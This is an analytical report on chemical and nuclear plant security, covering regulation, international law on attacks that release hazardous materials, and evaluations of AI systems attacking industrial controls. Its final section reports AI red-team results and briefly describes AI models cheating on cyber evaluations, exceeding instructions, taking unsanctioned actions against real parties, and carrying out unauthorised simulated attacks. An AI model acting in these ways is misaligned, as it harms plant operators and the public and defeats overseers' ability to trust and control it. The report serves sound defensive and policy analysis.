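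A manager at the chemical distributor Brenntag told Quartz that a company of its size would keep its security plans going, but that companies under financial pressure might not. If a company cuts spending, its computer security is likely to suffer sooner than its fences, because someone has to keep removing old accounts, fixing software and watching for intruders.

The lapse also reduced what the government knows about where chemicals are. GAO found in 2018 that more than 200 of the chemicals on the CFATS list may not be covered by the other main federal rules on reporting inventories. The immediate loss to local emergency planners was probably smaller, since 13 of the 15 planning committees GAO interviewed had no access to the CFATS data.

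### Which other American rules apply?

Two accident rules cover many of the same plants: the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) process safety management rule, which protects workers, and the EPA's risk management rule, which protects the public. Both require companies to analyse what could go wrong, maintain their safety equipment and investigate accidents. Neither sets specific cybersecurity requirements, but both call for plants to follow accepted engineering practice. An inspector could argue that this now includes the security assessment in the second edition of IEC 61511.

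The EPA announced in 2025 that it would reconsider the latest version of its risk management rule. A House bill introduced that December would forbid this, according to Congress Docket's *Chemical Disaster Prevention Act* (2025), but would not add protection against hacking.

Ports have stricter rules. A Coast Guard regulation that took effect in July 2025 requires regulated port facilities, including chemical plants and terminals, to appoint a cybersecurity officer and submit a cybersecurity plan by July 2027. A plant in a regulated port can therefore have very different duties from an inland plant that holds the same amount of chlorine.

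A law passed in 2022 will require companies in critical industries to tell CISA about major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress left CISA to define which companies must report. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 2 October 2026, about a year after the deadline for publishing it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Reports could help CISA warn other plants, but the rule would not require anyone to secure a controller.

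The EPA tried to go further for water utilities, telling states in March 2023 to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of public water systems. Three states sued, with support from water industry groups, arguing that the EPA had imposed a new requirement without following the proper procedure. A federal appeals court put the policy on hold that July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, Sabin (2026) counts this among several efforts that ran into legal, political or funding obstacles.

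An older law still requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and to write an emergency plan. It does not prescribe particular security measures, and it excludes small systems such as the one in Braham, a Minnesota city of 1,700 that lost the use of its treatment plant in the July 2026 attacks.

### How Europe and Britain divide the work

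| Law | Main purpose | Does it make chemical plants protect their controls from attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso III Directive (EU, 2012) | Preventing major accidents | Not specifically |
| NIS2 Directive (EU, 2022) | Cybersecurity | Yes, at most medium and large companies |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (EU, 2022) | Keeping essential services running | No; it leaves cybersecurity to NIS2 |
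| Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (Britain, 2015) | Preventing major accidents | Yes, as inspectors apply them |

The Seveso directive, named after an Italian town contaminated by a chemical release in 1976, works much like the EPA's accident rule but requires more inspections. Authorities normally inspect the most hazardous sites every year and the others every three years.

NIS2 adds the missing cybersecurity rules for many of these companies, requiring them to manage risks to their networks and to give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. It covers many more companies than CFATS did because it generally applies according to industry and size, not the danger of what a company stores. A small company with a large tank of a dangerous chemical may therefore fall outside it. Regulators usually investigate chemical companies only when there is some sign that they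 have broken the rules, whereas CFATS inspectors visited routinely. Many EU governments missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law.

The critical entities directive lets essential operators request background checks on people in sensitive jobs. It covers oil refineries and drinking water, but not chemical manufacturing.

Britain regulates safety and cybersecurity together at these sites. The accident regulations require operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent a major accident, and the Health and Safety Executive treats an attack on the controls as one possible cause. Its inspectors have guidance on the security of industrial control systems and can order a plant to make improvements. This approach seems best suited to the danger because the same regulator can consider the relief valve, the safety instrumented system and the network that connects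 to it. It works only if the inspectors understand both fields, and a regulator can easily have too few people who do, as CFATS did with its two analysts.

### Proposals since the 2026 water attacks

In August 2026, a group of Democrats in Congress asked GAO to examine how staff cuts had affected CISA, which had lost nearly a third of its workforce (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). CISA's acting director had said earlier that year that he planned to hire about 300 people.

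Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew a law that protects companies from being sued when they share information about cyber threats. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that they want the protection to last until 2035. A stopgap measure keeps the law in force only until 11 December 2026.

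Neither step would require a utility to change a default password or take a PLC off the open internet. A House bill introduced in 2025, before the attacks, comes closer to such a requirement. It would set up an industry body, modelled on the one for the American electricity grid, to write cybersecurity standards for water systems under the EPA's supervision. Utilities would have more say in the rules than they had in 2023, which might avoid another lawsuit but could also weaken the standards. The bill would not cover chemical plants.

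## How does international law classify an attack that releases chemicals or radiation from a facility?

The classification depends on whether there is a war, who attacked and what they intended. In war, one treaty restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, while chemical plants have only the protection that any civilian site has. In peacetime, two treaties make it a crime to cause a radioactive release by sabotaging a nuclear facility, but no treaty does the same for chemical plants. The ban on chemical weapons may fill part of that gap, but it is unsettled whether it covers gas that escapes from a plant's own tank.

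### Nuclear power stations in war

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, governs wars between states. Article 56 forbids attacks on dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations" if an attack may release dangerous forces, such as floodwater or radiation, and so cause severe losses among civilians. The ban applies even if the station is a military target, and it also covers other military targets at or near the station if hitting them may have the same result.

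A nuclear station loses this protection only if it supplies power in "regular, significant and direct support" of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Even then, the attacker must take all practical precautions against a release. The exception is narrow because an army can often cut the power lines instead, though doing so can also deprive the reactor's cooling system of outside power.

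The list in Article 56 does not include chemical plants, enrichment plants, research reactors or reprocessing plants. The protocol urges states to agree on extra protection for other objects that contain dangerous forces, but they have not agreed on any for chemical plants.

The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not ratified the protocol, so Article 56 does not bind them. Russia, Ukraine and China have ratified it. Britain and France joined but declared that they could not promise absolute protection to installations that help an enemy's war effort. States outside the protocol must still follow customary law, the unwritten rules that states generally observe as law. Dias, Hakmeh and Messmer (2024), in *Cybersecurity of the civil nuclear sector*, argue that customary law also requires particular care around nuclear stations, but such a duty would be weaker than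 a ban.

### What protects a chemical plant

Chemical plants are protected by the general rules for choosing targets, most of which bind every state. An army may attack only military objectives, meaning things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. Commanders must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a method of attack less likely to cause a release. The protocol also forbids methods of warfare that may be expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment.

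These rules let a commander weigh deaths against military gain, which Article 56 generally does not. Under them, an army might lawfully bomb an explosives factory knowing that some toxic gas would escape and kill people nearby, if the factory mattered enough to the war.

The judgement depends on a forecast, and models greatly overestimated the distance at which chlorine from the Graniteville wreck would kill people. A commander who trusts such models would call off attacks that a commander relying on the record of accidents would approve, and both could be acting in good faith.

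The protocol also forbids armies to destroy or "render useless" drinking water installations in order to deny people water. The ban could cover locking staff out of the controls, but only if the attacker did it for that purpose.

### Applying the rules to a cyber operation

The main attempt to apply these rules to hacking is the Tallinn Manual, written by legal experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. A second edition, Tallinn Manual 2.0, followed in 2017. It gives the views of a group of experts, so it does not bind states (Jensen, 2018).

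The second edition defines a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. A false command that releases chlorine on a town meets this test, just as a bomb that bursts the tank would.

An operation that only switches something off is harder to classify. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks that disabling a computer can be an attack if this significantly disrupts essential services, even without physical damage. In July 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, hackers disrupted American water systems. If Iran was responsible, stopping a town's water supply could be an unlawful attack on a civilian object under the ICRC's view, but might not be under a test that requires damage.

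Dias and colleagues go further and suggest that the NotPetya malware's effect on Chernobyl's radiation monitors in 2017 probably amounted to an attack under the laws of war. That seems doubtful if the plant is considered alone, since staff could still measure radiation by hand and nothing published suggests that the malware's makers targeted Chernobyl specifically. A stronger objection is that they released malware that spread indiscriminately to civilian computers around the world.

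The 2013 *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* has a rule on dangerous installations headed "Duty of care during attacks on dams, dykes, and nuclear electrical generating stations", and the second edition keeps the same heading. Both editions therefore keep the short list from Article 56, which omits chemical plants, but describe the duty as one of care, as in customary law.

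The manual also covers cyber operations outside war. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. Under the manual, a cyber operation counts as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one (Wydra, 2025). If they are grave enough to match an armed attack, the victim state may defend itself by force.

UN member states have agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, but many have said little about particular targets. Nuclear plants are an exception. The United States said in 2012 that causing a meltdown by cyber means could be a use of force. According to Dias and colleagues, Britain, Switzerland and New Zealand have since published positions that treat cyber operations against nuclear facilities as possible uses of force or armed attacks. The test concerns the harm rather than the type of site, so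 these statements do not show that chemical plants have less protection outside war.

States disagree more about operations that cause less harm. Most accept that a state violates another's sovereignty, and so breaks international law, if it seriously interferes with equipment on the other's territory. The African Union took this view in 2024. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break, so it would need another legal basis to object to an intrusion that did no lasting damage.

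### Can a plant's own chlorine be a chemical weapon?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines chemical weapons by their effects and intended use rather than by a list of poisons. The text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every such chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what states must declare and let inspectors check. Chlorine, for example, is not on the schedules and is legal for treating water, but it is a chemical weapon when loaded into a shell.

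Lawyers can argue either way about whether an intruder who opens a valve on a chlorine tank to poison people nearby has used a chemical weapon.

An intruder who releases a water plant's chlorine to kill people has arguably used a chemical weapon, because the purpose is no longer water treatment. The definition covers chemicals and munitions "together or separately", so the attacker needs no shell or bomb, and it does not matter whether malware counts as a "device". In Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* (2018), Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical weapons researcher, says chlorine is a chemical weapon if someone releases it in warfare, as terrorism or in any other deliberate act meant to harm. The OPCW's Director-General similarly said in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that a poison counts as a chemical weapon whenever someone uses it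 "for its toxic properties" to injure or kill. He was discussing the alleged poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, not an attack on a plant.

A comparison with Syria also supports this side. In January 2026, OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder of gas near Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people. An intruder at a chemical plant would release gas already stored near the victims instead of bringing it to them, but that seems a weak reason to treat the two attacks differently.

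The argument against classifying such an attack as chemical weapons use is that the intruder never possessed the chlorine. Much of the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with weapons that states make, store, declare and destroy, and a tank at someone else's waterworks does not fit easily into that scheme. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Sixty-Seventh Meeting* (2025) says that targeting chemical facilities may break international law "just like the use of chemical weapons", which treats the two as different acts. *Israel Iran Tensions Expose a Blind Spot in Global Chemical Nonproliferation* (Khan, 2026) calls for the convention to address "indirect forms of chemical warfare", which suggests that it does not clearly do so now.

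The argument for "yes" is stronger when the attacker wants people to breathe the gas, because the definition depends on purpose and makes no exception for chemicals that belong to someone else. The argument for "no" is stronger when the attacker wants to destroy a factory and the gas is a side effect. The answer is less clear when the attacker expects the gas to kill people but has another aim, though the Director-General's phrase "for its toxic properties" suggests that such knowledge alone would not be enough for a "yes".

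In practice, the attackers' intent would often be hard to prove. Changes to a controller's program may show that someone wanted the safety system to fail without showing whether they wanted an explosion, a poisonous cloud or a long shutdown. A year after the Triton attack, Schneider still did not know what the intruders had intended.

The classification matters because the ban on chemical weapons has no exception for valuable military targets. *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition* (2026) says that treaty and customary law together forbid the use of chemical weapons in all circumstances, though enforcement has been inconsistent. Customary law matters most for the few states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Arms Control Association (2021) listed these as Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

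A finding that chemical weapons were used would not necessarily lead to a trial at the International Criminal Court. *The Rome Statute Does Not Criminalise Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Opinio Juris, 2015) disputes disarmament expert Ralf Trapp's argument that the court's ban on poison and asphyxiating gases covers chemical weapons. A prosecutor could avoid that dispute by charging a deliberate attack on civilians instead.

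### What armies have done

In recent wars, armies have struck chemical plants and justified the strikes by the plants' military value. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, in what Just Security's legal experts call "unequivocally" an international armed conflict. Iran (2026) told the OPCW that the attacks had hit its chemical and petrochemical facilities. In April, Israel struck petrochemical sites in three areas. FDD's *Israeli Strikes Target Iran's Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a brief from a US think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, describes these strikes as attacks on chemical weapons work, but also reports that Israel's military linked two of the sites mainly to ballistic missiles.

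Either reason amounts to a claim that the plants were military objectives, so Israel was arguing within the general rules, not claiming that chemical plants have no protection. A statement about missiles does not show whether Israel properly weighed the danger of a release.

An earlier Israeli strike shows how little the OPCW can do. In June 2025, a reported attack near the Iranian city of Karaj hit a site next to a chemical facility that Iran had declared under the convention. Kayseri (2025), speaking for Türkiye, was "deeply concerned" about the possible consequences. The OPCW asked Iran whether toxic chemicals had escaped and was still waiting for an answer on 1 July. It had no mandate to inspect the site that was hit, because Iran had not declared it. Iran later said the attack had released no toxic material but could have been disastrous if it had destroyed the chemical store.

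The Director-General did not mention the new strikes on Iran when he addressed the OPCW's council on 10 March 2026. This is only weak evidence that he thought the convention did not cover them, because the strikes had begun less than two weeks earlier and he told the same meeting, when discussing alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, that his staff could not act there on their own initiative.

Fighting in Ukraine has also damaged chemical sites. *Examples of environmental harm in Ukraine*, by the British charity the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), describes a nitric acid explosion in Sievierodonetsk. Strikes on several other chemical stores have released unknown amounts of pollutants, according to CEOBS's *Joint investigation into the attacks on Kremenchuk oil refinery, Ukraine*. Russia has reported alleged Ukrainian "provocation" against industrial enterprises to the OPCW, according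 to a Russian letter circulated by the United Nations (2024), so at least one government has treated such incidents as a matter for the OPCW. But a wartime accusation is poor evidence of what Russia thinks the law forbids, particularly when its own forces are fighting around such plants.

Article 56 has had little visible effect at nuclear sites. In June 2025, the United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international inspection. Iran (2025) said the attacks had created a grave risk of radioactive and chemical contamination. The targets included enrichment plants, which Article 56 does not list, and none of the three countries had joined the protocol.

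Zaporizhzhia is a clearer case because it is a nuclear power station and the protocol binds both Russia and Ukraine. An attack in June 2026 cut the plant's outside power. Whether it broke Article 56 depends on whether it might have caused a release and severe civilian losses. An attacker could argue that this was unlikely because the reactors had long been idle and the plant had backup generators. That defence is weaker if the generators were already damaged or short of fuel.

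All of these attacks were physical, so they are only indirect evidence of how states would justify a cyberattack. A government usually has to explain why it bombed a factory, but it can deny hacking a plant and give no legal argument.

### Sabotage as a crime in peacetime

Most of the rules above bind states. To blame a government for a private group's attack, the victim generally has to show that the government directed or controlled the group. Even without such proof, a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to harm another state. Dias and colleagues think this duty applies to hacking.

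The nuclear treaties are the most specific about the people who carry out an attack. The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (2005) requires its members to criminalize using or damaging a nuclear facility in a way that releases or risks releasing radioactive material. The attacker must have intended to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage, or to force a government or someone else to act. Dias and colleagues read the offence as covering both digital and physical means.

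The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, as amended in 2005, covers sabotage of a nuclear facility, including "an act interfering with the operation" of one. It applies if the offender intends to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage through radiation, or knows that this is likely. A blackmailer who wanted only money could therefore be guilty if he knew the likely harm. The convention also requires states to protect their facilities against sabotage, and IAEA guidance helps them do so. The convention does not cover the actions of armed forces during a war, which the laws of war govern instead.

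No equivalent treaty covers sabotage of a chemical plant, so prosecutors would have to rely on more general laws:

- The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to enforce its ban against people under its jurisdiction, as Finabel (2024), an association of European armies, notes. This helps only if the release counts as use of a chemical weapon.
- A 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings covers lethal devices, including those that can kill by releasing toxic chemicals. A court would have to decide whether malware is such a device.
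- The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires members to punish people who damage data or seriously hinder a computer system. It does not distinguish a hacked chlorine tank from a hacked office.
- National laws against murder, sabotage and pollution apply in the ordinary way. An Australian court convicted Vitek Boden of causing serious environmental harm for the sewage release at Maroochy.

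A saboteur at a chemical plant may therefore face a long sentence under domestic law. The nuclear treaties add a shared definition of the crime and require each member to extradite suspects or submit their cases for prosecution. These provisions matter when the intruder is in another country, as the man charged over the Triton attack was.

### The same attack on a chlorine store and a reactor

Suppose intruders remotely take control of a chlorine store and a nuclear power station, and each site releases enough toxic or radioactive material to kill people nearby.

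| Situation | Chlorine store | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| War, by a state's forces | General targeting rules; chemical weapons ban if they meant to poison people | General targeting rules and a duty of care; Article 56 for states that joined the protocol |
| Peace, by a state's agents | Unlawful use of force, if the harm is comparable to that of a physical attack | The same |
| Peace, by private criminals | National law; chemical weapons offences if they meant to poison people | National law and both nuclear treaties |

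In war, the legality of attacking the chlorine store depends first on its use. If it serves only a town's water works, it is a civilian object and the attack is unlawful, however few people die. If it supplies a weapons factory, the attack might be lawful if the expected civilian deaths are not excessive and the attackers take precautions. But if the attackers release the gas to poison the factory's workers, the chemical weapons ban arguably makes the attack unlawful regardless of the factory's military value.

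A state that has joined the protocol could not justify the attack on the reactor by its military value unless the narrow exception for power supplies applied. A state outside the protocol could try, but Dias and colleagues find it hard to see how such an attack could be proportionate.

In peacetime, the legal difference between attacking the reactor and attacking the chlorine store is greatest if the criminals wanted a ransom and did not mean to hurt anyone. Prosecutors could use the physical protection convention in the reactor case if they proved that the intruders knew serious harm from radiation was likely. In the chlorine case, proof that the intruders knew serious harm was likely might support a charge of manslaughter or murder under national law, but probably not one of using a chemical weapon.

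## How well can AI systems attack industrial controls?

AI systems can break into small, poorly defended computer networks without human help. In May 2026, one became the first to complete a British government simulation of an attack on industrial controls. But no public test has shown an AI system defeating a safety instrumented system or causing a release. Most tests cover the early steps toward a release, in which an intruder gains access and plans the attack, so they provide little evidence about whether the industrial process would then become dangerous and the other layers of protection would fail.

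### The Cooling Tower simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising and measuring attacks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on an office network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

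In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, on both ranges. The model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, a later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

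Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough measure, since the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even at a 30 per cent rate, an attacker who could keep trying unnoticed would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). In a real plant, though, each failed attempt might alert the staff.

AISI's test ranges have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI also gives the model access to the network at the start. In these respects the ranges are easier to attack than a well-run plant. But AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) and thought a higher limit would have improved the results. It is now building ranges with active defences.

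None of the summaries on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 gives a newer Cooling Tower score. Later models would probably do better, since AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. The two newest models it had tested by May were ahead of that trend. But AISI measured the trend on tasks such as finding flaws in software and websites, not on industrial processes. Scores also need checking, because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

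TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* describes Dragos's investigation of an intruder who had entered a water utility's office network and told Claude to map it. Without being asked to look for industrial systems, Claude identified a server that managed industrial equipment and recommended it as a priority target. This could have shown an intruder who knew nothing about waterworks where to go next. However, finding the server is an early step, well short of changing a chemical dose.

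### Can AI supply the missing knowledge?

Intruders who reach industrial equipment often don't know how to damage it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky, quoted in Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), called many recent attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy". If AI could provide the engineering knowledge, it would remove one of the main obstacles between a break-in and physical damage. Two studies address whether AI can do this, but neither tests it fully.

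In summer 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude to attack a detailed model of a water treatment plant that it runs for CISA. PNNL wanted to recreate known kinds of attack quickly so that defenders could see which ones their systems missed. Its researchers supplied some ready-made tools and built software that let Claude turn plain-English instructions into a series of actions on the network. When one of the tools failed, Claude found another known technique that did the same job.

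Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that using Claude cut the time to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours. If "several weeks" means three 40-hour working weeks, Claude made the work 40 times faster. That is a large gain, but PNNL did not measure it by timing a second team that worked without AI. Experts also directed Claude and prepared tools for it, which is help an ordinary criminal would not have. Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports no change to the water or to the plant's equipment. The model PNNL used, Claude Sonnet 4, is now well behind the best models, so a repeat of the experiment would probably need less human preparation.

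The security vendor Frenos tested planning on a larger scale. It gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports these results:

| Models | Successful attack plans |
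|---|---|
| Three best of the ten | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, enough to rule out luck as the reason for such large gaps. Some models could know more about industrial systems, or some could have refused to help more often. Outsiders can't tell which, because Frenos did not name the models.

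More importantly, the study measured plans that nobody carried out. A plan that looks sound can fail because a valve is slower than the drawings suggest or an operator notices something odd. The Triton intruders presumably had a plan too, but they tripped the plant twice. Frenos sells security testing to industrial companies, so it benefits if they are worried, though it also pointed out that its setup was fairly simple and that a better one might have raised the scores.

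Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer watching for misuse. AISI found that recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also applies to industrial ranges, an open-weight model could match the May result on Cooling Tower between September and December 2026. AISI has not published such a score for an open-weight model.

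### An experiment on a real controller

Planning an attack is different from making it work on a physical device. The security company Forescout tested Claude on a single programmable logic controller (PLC) on a laboratory bench. Its researchers already had a working attack on a similar PLC and asked Claude to adapt it.

Claude succeeded only with a lot of help from the researchers, who steered it away from dead ends, corrected its mistakes and switched to a stronger version of the model partway through. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in usage fees. Once Claude could run its own code on the PLC, it needed only 12 minutes to produce two harmless demonstrations. Forescout then asked it to build something more capable, and Claude permanently disabled the device in the attempt.

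Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI. If so, Claude's uplift for an expert on this task was zero or negative. A beginner would have gained more from Claude's skill but could not have given it the help it needed. Forescout expects later models to need less help, which seems likely given how quickly models have improved at other cyber tasks. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, which came second to Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in April.

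Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, presents the experiment as a test of PLCs used by water utilities and other industries. But the tested device was not controlling pumps or treating water. The experiment therefore shows that an AI system can help someone take over a controller, but not what the intruder could then do to an industrial process.

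The ruined PLC suggests one way physical equipment makes attacks harder. On an office network, an AI system that makes a mistake can usually try again. On industrial equipment, an engineer is likely to inspect a controller that stops working, and if the controller belongs to a safety instrumented system, the process should shut down. Losing an ordinary controller is less likely to end safely, as the blast furnace at the German steel mill showed.

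### Hackers with AI-written scripts

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that hackers were using AI to write attack scripts for PLCs made by the German manufacturer Siemens (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, AA26-231A, 2026). The hackers looked for poorly protected PLCs exposed to the internet and disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Chemical plants and water works were among their most frequent targets.

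This is better evidence of real use than any laboratory test, because the agencies were describing hackers who were already attacking American equipment. The agencies judged that the hackers were probably studying their targets and refining their tools to disrupt plants later. In some cases the hackers had not only read data on a PLC but changed it.

The agencies list interference with emergency shutdown systems as a possible consequence, but they do not report that this has happened or that anyone has damaged a plant. The targeted products include safety controllers, but the list covers almost the whole Siemens range. It does not establish that the hackers had reached a safety controller at a working plant, or were looking for one in particular. The agencies also do not explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts, or say how many victims there were. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of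 hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, notes that they did not name a culprit.

According to the agencies, AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" that such attacks require. Forescout was attempting a very different task, which may explain why its experience seems to contradict this. The hackers used public information and known weaknesses against badly protected devices, while Forescout did specialist work on a device's internal code. At present AI seems to help most with attacks that were already fairly easy, but it could still do a good deal of harm by letting many more people attempt them.

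Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the reported activity was the first half of an attack and that the second half would be "cheap". His claim is plausible if the aim is to stop a pump or lock out the staff, as the attackers did at American water utilities in July. It is much less plausible if the aim is a release at a chemical plant, where attackers would still have to learn how the process works and get past safeguards that have no computer in them.

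### OpenAI's assessment of Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This threshold in the company's safety framework roughly means that a model can break into many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI based the decision on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its actions during training and testing.

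OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By then, OpenAI had gone from saying it "cannot rule out" that the model meets the threshold to stating in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it does. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI initially limited the model to defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, blocked requests to create attacks, and planned to give approved security professionals wider access later. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, two tests of exploiting software flaws.

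Astra is the strongest evidence that AI can handle the break-in. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems would be useful against the firewalls and workstations between a plant's office network and its controllers. The Triton intruders took months to get past these barriers. Astra is much weaker evidence that AI can manipulate the plant itself, because the threshold concerns computer systems in general, and a model could meet it without knowing what happens when a particular vessel overheats.

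### Has any test measured a release?

No public test appears to have combined an AI attacker, a working safety system, a physical process and a measurement of what escaped.

| Test | What the AI system did | Physical process | Safety system | Release measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Completed a simulated industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts | No physical effect reported | None reported | No |
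| PNNL, 2025 | Recreated attacks in about three hours | Model water plant; no physical effect reported | None reported | No |
| Frenos, October 2026 | Wrote attack plans; three models succeeded about 90% of the time | None | None | No |
| Forescout, September 2026 | Took over one PLC with expert help | None | None | No |
| OpenAI, August–September 2026 | Met the Critical threshold for cyber capability | None reported | None reported | No |

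Forescout's earlier research came closest to a safety system, with a scenario in which an attacker overrode the one on a movable bridge. Human experts did that work, and the company says it took substantial skill and effort. Governments may have run fuller tests with AI and kept the results secret, which they would have good reason to do.

Better AI hacking could raise the risk of a release even if AI never helps with the later steps, because more intruders would reach the controls. In the worked example of the heated vessel, an attack that had defeated both computer layers had only a one in a hundred chance of causing a release. If AI enabled ten such attacks at ten similar plants, the chance of at least one release would be about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰), even though no single attack would be more dangerous. That figure depends on how many attackers get that far, which no one can predict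 from the tests.

### AI for defending plants

Defenders can use the same abilities. PNNL's method lets a plant's security staff repeat an attack after changing their defences to see whether the change worked. Few organisations could do this often when each attempt took weeks.

AI can also speed up investigations. Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes* describes an AI model that examined data from a real industrial site and produced a "solid first pass" in about ten minutes. The company thought the investigation would take one of its best analysts 120 hours. Insane Cyber sells security services and is comparing a first pass with a whole investigation, so the real saving must be smaller than these figures suggest. Even so, a quick first pass would have been valuable at the Saudi refinery, where nobody looked for an intruder after the June shutdown.

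Another approach is to check whether a plant's readings make physical sense. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) argues that nuclear sites need defences that combine AI with an understanding of the plant's physics, because ordinary network monitoring can miss forged sensor readings. Suppose the heated vessel holds 10 tonnes of a liquid similar to water, and the steam coil supplies 500 kilowatts of heat. The liquid should warm by about 0.7°C a minute. If the display shows a steady temperature for ten minutes while the steam is on, the reading is about 7°C lower than expected, and something is wrong with the sensor, the steam supply or the data. This check is useful only if the measurements it relies on, such as the steam flow, come from equipment that the intruder has not reached.

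AI developers have also begun to sell models for this work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, an announcement from November 2026, introduces a model that finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes for them, and lists critical infrastructure among the things it can help defend. Plants may benefit less than software companies, because they are often slow to install fixes. If both sides can find a flaw quickly, attackers have the advantage until the plant installs the fix.

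Letting an AI system act on a live plant is itself risky. Sabin points out that even a failed attack can disrupt industrial equipment by sending unexpected network traffic, and a defensive test could do the same. Forescout thinks an authorised AI system taking the wrong action is a more immediate danger than one deciding to attack. AISI has seen AI agents exceed their instructions during its own cyber tests, and in one case they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope its users set, but a plant would still be wise to try such a model on a replica first.

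Small utilities may struggle to run such tools or check their output. The White House, AI companies and security organisations have started programmes to reduce the cost, according to Sabin. The main advice in the August advisory requires no AI. It starts with taking PLCs off the open internet, and is much like what water utilities were told in July. The scripts that the agencies described depend on finding devices that are still exposed.

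## Do AI developers' chemical and nuclear assessments count attacks on facilities?

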